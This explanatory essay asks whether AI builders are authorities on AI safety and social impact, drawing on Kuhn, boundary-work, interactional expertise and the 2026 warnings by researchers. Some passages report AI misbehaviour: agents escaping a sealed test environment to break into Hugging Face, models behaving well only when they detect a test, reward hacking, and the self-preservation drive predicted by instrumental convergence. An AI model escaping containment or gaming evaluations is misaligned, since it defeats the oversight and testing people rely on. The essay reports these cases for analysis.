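# Whether AI Researchers Are Authorities on AI Safety and AI's Effects on Society

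## What is being asked, and about whom

AI researchers design, train and test artificial intelligence systems at universities and companies. Governments, courts and journalists ask them how these systems work, whether they are safe, and how they will affect jobs and politics. People disagree about whether skill at building AI qualifies anyone to answer the questions about safety and society. This disagreement became much more public in September 2026.

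Early that month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that on 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist with a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

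On 23 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) addressed the UN Security Council. *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the council that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to it. In May 2023 many of the best-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field, 2025). Employees of AI companies published a letter in 2026.

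Some politicians treat these warnings as expert testimony. The US senator Bernie Sanders told Newsnight that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves give such warnings. The science writer Philip Ball attacked that remark in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He complained that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at his number, and that Coxon's account on CNN of how extinction might happen required no inside knowledge. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill wrote in The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026) that Hinton's claims far exceed his expertise. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls making claims outside one's expertise "epistemic trespassing".

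The dispute is about researchers' optimistic forecasts as well as their warnings. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate and co-founder of Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Ball is as scornful of that as of the extinction warnings, because it doesn't match drug developers' experience. The people who build AI also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, as eminent in the field as Hinton, considers the risk of an AI catastrophe effectively zero. Trusting the builders is therefore not enough to decide what to believe.

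### Who counts as an AI researcher

AI research has no licence and no professional register. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found no list of AI researchers to survey for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, so they made one. They included every author of a paper posted to a large online repository between January 2020 and February 2024 under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, or computation and language. The list covered 43,325 papers and 165,226 authors. They invited about 100,000 of these authors and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had a PhD, and 75% described their job as mostly involving AI.

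This broad category also includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it. The dispute is about the authority of a smaller group, people whose background and work are in designing, training or testing AI systems. Some executives fit this description better than others. News reports quote Amodei and Altman side by side, but Amodei led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, while Altman made his career as an investor and entrepreneur.

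The researchers the public hears from may also be unusual. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. I would not rely heavily on that figure.

Respondents could name only one main worry, so the figure for extinction excludes anyone who ranked it second. The researchers counted worries about alignment and control separately (another 4%). They ran the survey in June and July 2024, before most of the systems that now cause alarm existed.

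AI researchers specialise early. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, sorted 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences into five subfields and found marked differences between them, such as how closely each works with industry. They also found that all five draw more on outside disciplines than they used to, which suggests that the subfields aren't isolated. But a field can draw more on other disciplines while each of its members stays narrow, and counts of papers and citations can't show whether this is happening.

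For describing what somebody does all day, even five subfields are too coarse. Some common specialties are:

- Computer vision: getting information out of images and video, such as the outline of a tumour in a scan.
- Reinforcement learning: training a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success.
- Interpretability: examining the numbers inside a trained model to work out how it produces its answers.
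- Chip-level optimisation: rewriting the code that runs on the processors so that the same calculation finishes sooner.

An engineer in the last of these jobs might work on "attention", the step in which a language model weighs each word of a text against the others. Much of this step's time is spent moving numbers between the chip's large, slow memory and its small, fast one. The engineer breaks the calculation into blocks that fit in the fast memory, checks that the results match the old version to within rounding error, and measures the gain in speed. Companies prize this skill because faster code makes every training run cheaper. The work doesn't require the engineer to know how the model responds to a request for help with a pathogen, or how a hospital or an employer will use it. The engineer may know these things from colleagues or from reading, but the job doesn't teach them. An interpretability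 researcher's work is much more relevant to whether a model might deceive its users, but it doesn't teach labour economics either.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) likens AI researchers to someone who knows everything about cement but is not an expert on where to put the emergency exits. He thinks the danger from AI is grave, and he aimed the comparison at researchers who dismiss it. Cantrill makes nearly the same argument against researchers who warn about it. Narrow training is normal in science, and the historian Thomas Kuhn thought that science advances partly because of it.

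### Alignment research and safety engineering

Two groups of specialists study how AI systems, or machines in general, go wrong. One group is alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates alignment research's growth into an organised field to the mid-2010s and traces its ideas to the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on existential risk. One of the field's central ideas is "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are.

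Safety engineering is an older field. Safety engineers analyse hazards in aircraft, reactors, medical devices and other systems, and treat the operators, procedures and maintenance crew as parts of the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board sends a team from several specialties to investigate a crash because, as The Observation Deck points out, failures in different domains can combine to cause an accident.

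An incident from July 2026 shows how the two approaches differ. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment got out and broke into Hugging Face. An alignment researcher would ask why the agents did this when their instructions ruled it out, while a safety engineer would ask why a way out existed and who was watching. According to Ball, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes the safety engineer's approach. She says that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet.

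An AI researcher may have training in both of these disciplines, or in neither. Bo and colleagues found some evidence that, even within AI safety and ethics, researchers with a technical focus collaborate across disciplines less than others do. Their survey covered only 93 researchers, though, recruited mainly through one conference, and it left out people who build AI but don't work on safety or ethics.

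### Knowing and deciding

The word "authority" has two meanings here. A person has epistemic authority on a question if they are reliable enough about it that others have good reason to believe what they say. A person has decision authority if they have the right to decide what is done. A surgeon may know better than the patient how likely an operation is to succeed, but the patient still decides whether to have it.

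Speakers at the Security Council meeting differed on how expertise in AI relates to the authority to make decisions about it. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, accepted the company heads' judgment of the risks, saying of their warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", but he said that preventing disaster could not be left to them. Altman agreed on this last point. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he told the council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He concluded that countries should build up their own expertise and that the UN should stay out of regulation.

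Epistemic authority also depends on who is listening. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, treats authority as a relation between two parties and expertise as a fixed threshold. So an AI researcher who has read a dozen papers on employment may be an authority for a senator who has read none, while still falling well short of expertise. Whether the senator should rely on the researcher depends partly on whether a labour economist is available.

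Philosophers disagree about whether an authority must be better placed to know than others, or only be thought to be. People are much more likely to think this of someone who has won a Nobel prize or been invited to the Security Council. The dispute about AI researchers is over whether they really are better placed to know, and on which questions.

### Four kinds of question

"Is AI safe?" runs together several questions that call for different knowledge.

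Some questions are about how a system behaves, such as what OpenAI's agents did, in what order, and whether they would do it again under the same conditions. The evidence on such questions consists of logs and repeated trials, and the company that built the system usually holds most of it.

Other questions are about how likely a system is to cause serious harm. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% answers one of these, and Yampolskiy's 99% answers a similar one. Any such estimate requires both a forecast of what AI will be able to do and knowledge of what stands between that ability and the harm, such as the difficulty of making a pathogen or the safeguards on nuclear weapons. A RAND study of extinction risk, which The Observation Deck recommends, covered only the second part. Its three authors consulted eleven colleagues, including six experts on biotechnology and two on nuclear weapons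 but none on AI, because they wanted to establish what abilities an AI would need, not to predict whether it would get them. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but an overall probability also requires the forecast.

Other questions concern AI's effects on jobs or politics, such as how many office jobs will disappear in ten years or whether faked videos will change how people vote. Economists, like AI researchers, forecast some of these effects. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) discusses a chart in which the economist Tom Cunningham separates predictions of AI's economic impact by "AI insiders" from those by economists and institutions. The two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. The Jakarta Post's *Those who most need to understand AI don't get it* (2026), whose writer founded a web software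 company thirty years ago, argues that most technologists naively expect abundance for everyone, while economists neglect extreme outcomes because they assume markets will adjust smoothly.

The last question is which risks are worth taking. Suppose two people agree that a new model carries a 1% chance of disaster and a 20% chance of curing a major disease. They can still disagree about whether to build it, and learning more about the model may not resolve their disagreement. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of AI researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate survey from 2023. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries. Some of the gap may come from different beliefs about what AI can do, and some from caring about different things or expecting to be among the people who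 gain.

AI researchers themselves worry about all four. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists replies from the same survey. One respondent regrets the lack of a strong theory of what happens inside an AI, another fears a rogue system and human extinction, and a third expects massive unemployment among white-collar workers. One fears that powerful AI is coming before anyone has made it safe, and another worries mainly that progress might stall.

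There are three main positions on whose answers should count. Some people hold that those who build AI understand it best, so governments and the public should trust their judgement about its dangers and effects above other people's. Others hold that AI researchers are outsiders on questions of safety and society, and that their technical training gives their opinions on these questions no special weight. Still others would divide authority by question, giving builders, other specialists and the public the most say on different matters.

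## Kuhn and later sociologists on what specialised training does

Kuhn, who trained as a physicist before turning to the history of science, set out his account of scientific training in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which popularised the term "paradigm". After critics complained that he used the word in too many ways, he stressed one meaning above the rest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. In this sense, a paradigm is a solved problem that a whole field admires and copies, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. The field builds a framework of shared theories, instruments and standards around such examples. Kuhn called research that takes this framework for granted "normal science".

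### Why narrow training works

Scientists learn from the framework which problems to work on. Kuhn compared these problems to jigsaws and crosswords. People who start a puzzle can be confident it has a solution, and they accept rules about what counts as one. For example, a child who scatters jigsaw pieces on a table may make a pretty picture without solving the jigsaw.

Kuhn's example of such a rule is Newton's law of gravity. In the first half of the eighteenth century, nobody could derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some scientists proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances, but Kuhn thought this would have replaced the puzzle with a different one. Scientists kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it. When an attempt to solve a puzzle in normal science fails, colleagues usually blame the scientist rather than the theory.

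Many important problems aren't puzzles in this sense. Kuhn mentions a cure for cancer and the design of a lasting peace, which may have no solution, like a jigsaw whose pieces come from two different boxes. Scientists tend to reject such problems as metaphysics, as another discipline's concern, or as too messy to be worth the time. Kuhn says a paradigm can cut a field off from socially important problems that scientists can't state with the tools they have.

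Science students learn the framework from textbooks. In Kuhn's day, a physics student could reach the third or fourth year of graduate school having read little else, whereas history students read original works that contradict one another and have to judge between them. Kuhn called scientific training "a narrow and rigid education", perhaps narrower than any other except orthodox theology. But he also thought it equipped scientists almost perfectly to solve puzzles within their field.

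Kuhn also says that scientists write for colleagues who share their standards, so they don't have to defend first principles in every paper. Even an obscure poet, he says, cares more than a scientist does about what the public thinks of the work. Scientists can also pick problems they expect to solve. Engineers often can't, because a town may need a bridge whether or not the tools to build it exist. Social scientists often choose a topic, such as racial discrimination or the business cycle, because it matters to society. Kuhn asks whether we should expect natural or social scientists to solve problems faster, and clearly thinks the answer is natural scientists.

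Kuhn admitted that this training doesn't prepare people to find a fresh approach when the framework fails. But he thought that a field with rigid members could still change frameworks, as long as somebody, usually young or new to the field, proposed an alternative and the others had a generation to accept it. Rigidity can even help, because people with firm expectations notice when something has gone wrong.

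All this is a historian's interpretation. Kuhn drew mainly on physics, astronomy and chemistry, and he called his generalisations about scientific communities tentative. He didn't compare narrowly trained scientists with broadly trained ones to see who reasoned better.

### What a field is competent to judge

Kuhn's account strengthens AI researchers' authority on some questions and weakens it on others. For Kuhn, only the members of a field can judge whether someone has solved one of its puzzles, because only they share the necessary training. Suppose a company claims that a new training method makes its models better at mathematics. AI researchers are the right people to judge whether the improvement is real or whether the test questions leaked into the training data, and a senator should not overrule them.

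This authority comes from the problems the field has learned to solve. AI researchers share many worked examples of how to make a network learn, but they have none of how a labour market absorbs a new technology, though economists have some. Kuhn doesn't say that a field's authority is limited in this way, because he was explaining how science progresses and not whom governments should listen to, but his account strongly suggests it. People who have spent their careers on solvable problems may also be worse than others at judging problems that might not be solvable, though Kuhn offers no evidence on that.

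Kuhn describes an unwritten rule that scientists must not appeal to heads of state or the general public in scientific matters. He argued that if outsiders settled disputes between rival frameworks, any resulting revolution would not be scientific. According to the sociologist Fuller (2023), Kuhn identified the legacy of Francis Bacon, a central figure in the birth of modern science, with the Royal Society of London, the first self-governing scientific institution.

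Taken literally, Kuhn's rule doesn't forbid AI researchers' public letters or their employers' speeches to the UN Security Council. The May 2023 statement was about which dangers deserve priority, which isn't a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, and nobody asked the Security Council to decide which neural network design works best.

But if the letters concern matters outside science, as this defence holds, the signatories can't claim the exclusive competence that Kuhn attributes to scientists. They are then well-informed citizens whose knowledge bears on part of the question.

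The letters also depend on predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, which look more like scientific matters. The field is split on these predictions, with Hinton on one side and LeCun on the other. Kuhn describes scientists arguing such questions out among themselves until almost all of them agree. Going to the public before then looks much more like what the rule forbids. A signatory could fairly reply that Kuhn allowed a generation for scientists to change their minds, and that a government facing a possible catastrophe within ten years can't wait that long.

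### How well the account fits AI

Parts of AI research look a lot like normal science. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A good benchmark has known answers and tests skill, and it doesn't matter much whether anybody needs those particular answers. An engineer who speeds up a model's attention step is also solving a puzzle, because the code must run faster and still produce the same output as before.

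Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist, saw the same attitude there. Agre (1997) recalls colleagues telling him that he should criticise other people's work only by building a system that did better on the same problem.

In other respects AI is closer to engineering, which Kuhn explicitly contrasted with science. The field has long moved between the two. Agre remembers researchers who made large claims about knowledge or learning. When critics said they had misdescribed how people think, the researchers replied that this didn't matter because the system worked.

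Early AI researchers had much of the insulation that Kuhn describes. The US military paid for the main laboratories and gave them little detailed direction for over twenty years. Researchers at AI companies today have less of it. They often take on a problem because customers will pay for a solution or because a rival is ahead.

This weakens Kuhn's case for narrowness, since these researchers can't always choose problems they expect to solve. It also weakens the charge that they never meet anything outside the framework. When a company's chatbot gives a distressed user bad advice, some of the company's researchers have to deal with a problem that didn't come from a benchmark.

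AI safety fits Kuhn's account even less well. He said that before a field has a shared framework, competing schools question one another's foundations, and progress is hard to find except within a school. Alignment researchers and safety engineers asked different questions about OpenAI's escaped agents, and neither group has to accept the other's idea of what counts as an answer.

Kuhn also suggested that people no longer worry about whether their field is a science once they agree on what it has achieved. Alignment researchers don't fully agree on what their field has achieved. One of their best-known products is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, defended it against colleagues who thought it had mainly sped up commercial AI.

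If AI safety is at this early stage, then nobody, including alignment researchers and safety engineers, has the kind of authority over it that physicists have over physics. They may still know a great deal. Kuhn thought that people in such fields practise science, but that their results don't accumulate as they do in a mature field.

AI as a whole has not always had a single framework either. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, traces two opposed visions of the computer back to the early 1950s. Some pioneers wanted to express thought as rules for handling symbols, and others wanted to imitate the brain's networks of cells. The first approach dominated for decades, but today's language models came from the second.

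### Boundary-work and Hubert Dreyfus

Kuhn mostly assumed that a field knows who its members are. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists convince others of where science ends. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he gave the name "boundary-work" to their habit of describing science in ways that exclude rivals. Scientists who succeed at this gain public trust, money and jobs, and keep politicians out of their affairs.

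Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London. Tyndall competed with the Church and with engineers for public esteem. He said that science was useful and stuck to observable facts when he argued against the clergy, but when he argued against the engineers, he said that it was theoretical, looked behind the facts, and deserved support as part of high culture even if it had no use.

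Tyndall stressed whichever side of science, practical or theoretical, helped him at the time. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of lying, because science is both. The strategy didn't always work. When Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on lighting Britain's lighthouses, the Board followed its engineers instead, and he resigned in protest in 1882.

In another of Gieryn's cases, the boundary ran between two groups who both claimed to be scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe taught phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on it. Combe answered that anatomists had already shown their contempt for phrenology and couldn't judge it fairly, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. The anatomists won, and Combe failed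 to get a chair at the university. Phrenologists also couldn't use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts.

The anatomists had reputations and jobs to protect, but they were also right about phrenology. A group's interest in keeping someone out is a reason to check its arguments, but it doesn't make them wrong.

AI researchers did boundary-work of their own against Dreyfus in the 1960s. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT when his students told him that the computer had made the theories in his courses obsolete. He responded with *Alchemy and AI*, a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, the RAND official who hired him had expected an impartial critic and delayed the paper's publication.

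Seymour Papert, a mathematician and leading AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Dreyfus had argued in the *Review of Metaphysics* that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert complained of "this intrusion of the Review of Metaphysics into control engineering". He said that engineers could settle the question by routine calculation and that the philosophers Dreyfus cited had nothing to add. He called Dreyfus an amateur who knew nothing about the technical issues.

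Papert had real arguments too. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play against a program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Papert also showed that when one method of solving a problem was too slow, Dreyfus tended to conclude that no method would work. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, without considering what a machine a million times larger might do.

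Papert thought that Maurice Merleau-Ponty, one of the philosophers Dreyfus relied on, was relevant to the "grave social and psychological problems" that robots would bring. He left it to engineers to say what machines could do, but thought philosophers might help with how machines would affect people. An AI researcher who now forecasts the end of office work is therefore speaking about a subject to which Papert thought philosophers could contribute.

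Dreyfus was wrong about a good deal. He thought chess and go were among the activities that would need an entirely new kind of computer, but programs on digital computers now beat the best human players at both. His doubt that programmers could write down as rules everything people know about ordinary life was better founded, and modern systems learn from examples instead.

His admirers have recently rediscovered him as a prophet. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* says that the revival has the tone of a conspiracy theory. It seems fairest to say that he was an outsider who noticed a weakness in the approach most insiders were committed to, but who made bad mistakes about what computers could do, which the insiders understood much better.

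People on several sides of the present dispute do boundary-work. Bryan Cantrill treats extinction as a question outside computer science when he says that Hinton's claims exceed his expertise. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that nobody can govern technology they don't understand, which placed regulation outside the UN's domain. Gieryn's idea helps listeners notice what each speaker stands to gain, but they still have to find out what each speaker knows.

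### Talking like a physicist

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, looked for a better way to tell who understands a field. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field as its members do without being able to do that work. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists for a long time.

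Collins was his own best example. Since 1972 he had been studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as the collision of two black holes. He couldn't build a detector or do the calculations, but he could follow the physicists' arguments and join in.

In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions about the field. Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them in writing. Nine researchers from the field read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the real physicist. Seven said they couldn't tell, and two picked Collins.

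The experiment was very small, with one sociologist and nine judges. Its questions also tested talk, which Collins was good at, and left out calculation and laboratory work. But some people do fail tests of this kind. Collins, Evans and their colleagues ran similar ones in which colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and people without perfect pitch pretended to have it. Judges had great trouble spotting the colour-blind people, who had grown up surrounded by talk about colour. They usually caught the people without perfect pitch, who had not spent their lives among people who have it.

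About ten years later Collins took a more elaborate test, with eight questions and several comparison groups. He scored close to gravitational-wave physicists and markedly better than those in other specialties. So decades of listening to gravitational-wave physicists had taught him more about their field than training in physics had taught the physicists from other specialties.

An AI researcher who wants to speak about employment or pandemics can understand a field such as labour economics well without ever publishing in it. But Collins had spent over thirty years among the physicists he studied, and he and Evans don't think that reading papers is a substitute for spending time with specialists. Someone who only reads can't tell which published results the specialists quietly ignore. By this standard, an AI researcher who has read a dozen papers on employment is still far from interactional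 expertise.

People outside AI can take the same route. A philosopher or civil servant who spends years among AI researchers could learn to judge many of their arguments. Such people would be especially useful on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Collins and Evans later used their distinction to propose who should advise governments.

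But their test needed judges from inside the field, and most audiences have none. A senator who hears an AI researcher talk fluently about engineered viruses can't tell whether the fluency comes from years among virologists or a weekend of reading, though a virologist could probably tell within a few questions.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Some people have contributory expertise without formal qualifications. The best-known examples are sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whom Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, interviewed after the Chernobyl accident.

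In May 1986 heavy rain brought radioactive caesium from Chernobyl down on the Cumbrian hills. The government at first said there was nothing to worry about, but in June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, based on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which bind it so that plants can't take it up. In the acidic, peaty soil of the Cumbrian hills, the grass could still take up caesium, and the sheep kept eating the contaminated grass. Some British farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

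The scientists also got farming wrong. They advised farmers to hold back their lambs until the radioactivity fell, but hill farms have little valley grass, and overgrazing that grass would have damaged the next year's flock. One adviser suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said no hill sheep would eat.

In one experiment, scientists spread a clay mineral on the ground to test whether it would bind the caesium, and fenced in sheep on the treated plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in pens and spoil the results. The scientists went ahead but later abandoned the experiment, largely for the reasons the farmers had given.

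Collins and Evans regard these farmers as experts without certificates. That seems right for sheep, grass and the yearly routine of a hill farm. But it doesn't mean the farmers could have replaced the scientists, because the mistake behind the three-week forecast was largely about soil chemistry. A farmer could have told the scientists that the ground was peat, but not what caesium does in peat. The scientists needed to ask more questions of both the farmers and other scientists.

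Some people who use AI systems or see their effects have knowledge like the farmers'. A nurse who uses an AI system to decide which patients to see first knows how tired staff respond to dozens of false alarms in a night. A teacher knows which pupils have stopped writing their own essays. The people who trained the model usually don't know these things, but could easily learn them by asking, as with the farmers' knowledge of straw. The nurse's experience does not, however, give her special insight into whether a more capable system would deceive its developers.

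### How training narrowed one AI researcher

Unlike Kuhn and Wynne, who studied experts from outside, Agre described what had happened to his own mind. He reached graduate school at MIT knowing little beyond mathematics and computers. Halfway through his first year, this struck him so strongly that he took a year off to travel and read.

When he came back, he found that besides having missed out on other subjects, he couldn't find an original thesis topic. Whatever he looked at seemed to lead to one of a few technical solutions that somebody had already worked out. For a time he studied how a machine might learn a concept from examples, but each attempt ended in the same mathematical structure, which earlier researchers had already explored.

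Agre turned to other disciplines for ideas and found that he could read them only at a popular level. He knew the words, but he read every text as a description of how some mechanism works, and any text that wasn't one seemed merely vague to him. He thought this was common in AI and probably in other technical fields.

The field's vocabulary also made it hard for Agre to disagree with his colleagues. AI researchers used "planning" in a precise technical sense, for a program that builds a list of steps and then carries them out, but they also used it for anything orderly that people do. If Agre said that people mostly get through the day without plans in the technical sense, his colleagues heard the absurd claim that human behaviour has no order at all. If he built a program that worked differently, they could always describe it as a slightly new kind of planner. They did this honestly, because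 the field's terms were loose enough to cover whatever he came up with.

He was slow to break away from his training. For a couple of years he kept detailed notes on chores such as washing the dishes, and through them became convinced that the theories he had learned didn't describe his own life. He read Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel but understood little at first, because he was still looking for mechanisms. Eventually he stopped translating their writing into technical terms and tried to learn their language as they used it, and felt a kind of vertigo as he did.

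Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, also built programs that improvised instead of planning. Years later Agre saw that they had built in some of the assumptions he was trying to escape, such as that a program has a view of its whole world from above.

This is one man's memoir, and he wrote it after leaving the field. People who were happy in AI would probably describe it differently. He writes mostly about symbolic AI, and students who train neural networks today learn different habits.

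Agre's account is still valuable because it describes how a researcher can read widely outside AI yet think narrowly, by turning everything into the kind of problem that AI researchers already know how to solve. An AI researcher who reads labour economics this way might come away with a list of tasks that machines can do and miss most of what economists say about wages, unions and bargaining.

Agre's remedy was a "critical technical practice", in which people build systems and examine the assumptions behind them at the same time. Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, quotes him as saying that it would not be modelled on Kuhn's normal science. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, reads him as treating AI as a kind of philosophy in mathematical form that takes many of its assumptions from inherited metaphors.

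Kuhn thought that scientists make progress partly because they don't constantly question their foundations. Agre, by contrast, thought that AI researchers had stopped making progress on some problems because they never questioned theirs.

Both may be right about different periods or different problems. Agre's career also supports Kuhn's view that a field of rigid people can make room for a dissenter. A foundation that supported military research paid for his first five years of graduate school, and he did some of his reading in philosophy and literary theory on that money. MIT also left students it considered clever largely free to follow odd ideas.

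## The case for trusting the people who build AI

The people who build AI know things about it that hardly anyone else does, even if their training is narrow. Many people conclude that governments should therefore take their word about AI's dangers, and Bernie Sanders came close to that conclusion on Newsnight.

People who have worked at the companies make the same appeal. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

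### What builders know

People who build AI systems know how those systems learn, so they know some of the ways the systems go wrong. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, compares today's training methods to rewarding drivers for arriving early while putting speed detectors along the highway. The drivers work out where the detectors are and slow down only there, and very clever drivers might hack the detectors. Bengio says that AI systems already behave well when they detect a test. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task.

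A builder who saw a model's excellent safety scores would ask whether the model had recognised the test and behaved differently because of it, while someone who didn't know this could happen might conclude that the model was safe. Much of what builders know is never published. Engineers learn from experience which scores to distrust and how to tell when a training run is about to fail, and they see new results months before outsiders do.

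Builders can also tell which safeguards are feasible. Suppose a legislature wants to require that no model ever give instructions for making a pathogen. A builder can explain that further training will make a model refuse most such requests, but that anyone with their own copy of the model can train the refusals away. A legislature that didn't know this might pass a law that nobody can comply with.

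The claim's defenders only have to show that nobody is better than builders at predicting catastrophes, even if builders aren't good at it. A virologist, for example, knows how hard it is to make a virus, but has to ask somebody else how much AI will be able to help in five years.

Being better informed than everyone else may not be enough to make someone an expert, though. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, also requires a minimum level of knowledge. Builders easily meet this standard on how models behave in training, but it's possible that nobody meets it on whether AI will kill everyone.

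Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts making judgements under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be right than novices, and that they are prone to much the same biases. His claim is about experts in general, but it seems much less plausible for an engineer who finds out within hours whether a prediction about a training run was right than for someone estimating the chance of extinction.

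### Warnings against interest

People sensibly discount claims that benefit the speaker. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. By the same reasoning, we should take a drug company very seriously if it announces that its own drug is dangerous. AI builders who say their technology could kill people seem to be in a similar position.

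Coxon gave up his job to issue his warning. Bengio told CBS News that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier, and that like most people he had focused on the good side of his work. Saying this about the research that made him famous must have been unpleasant.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) that the companies' warnings serve partly to make the speakers look ethical. He also worries that big companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*.

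But LeCun also calls the talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in his interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Both claims could be true, because strict rules might hurt the whole industry but hurt its largest companies least. If he is right about the marketing, though, it's hard to dismiss the warnings as a sales pitch.

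So the argument from interest is stronger for Coxon, who resigned, than for Dario Amodei or Sam Altman, who run companies that new rules might protect. Bengio is in between. He runs LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to develop safe AI. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026. He therefore has some interest in people taking the danger seriously, though he was warning about it long before the award.

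A warning that goes against the speaker's own interests is much stronger evidence that the speaker is honest than that the speaker is right. LeCun calls Amodei "deluded" and says that effective altruists in the AI companies suffer from "paranoia". (Effective altruism is a philosophical movement, many of whose members worry about AI.) Both accusations make sense only if the people he is criticising mean what they say.

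### Builders on both sides

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried about where AI is heading, but LeCun isn't.

Hinton relies surprisingly little on his technical experience, and one can follow his argument without knowing how neural networks work. When he told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, he added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." He is cautious because people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. He also says such a system could do harm by, for example, manipulating people, designing viruses or launching cyberattacks.

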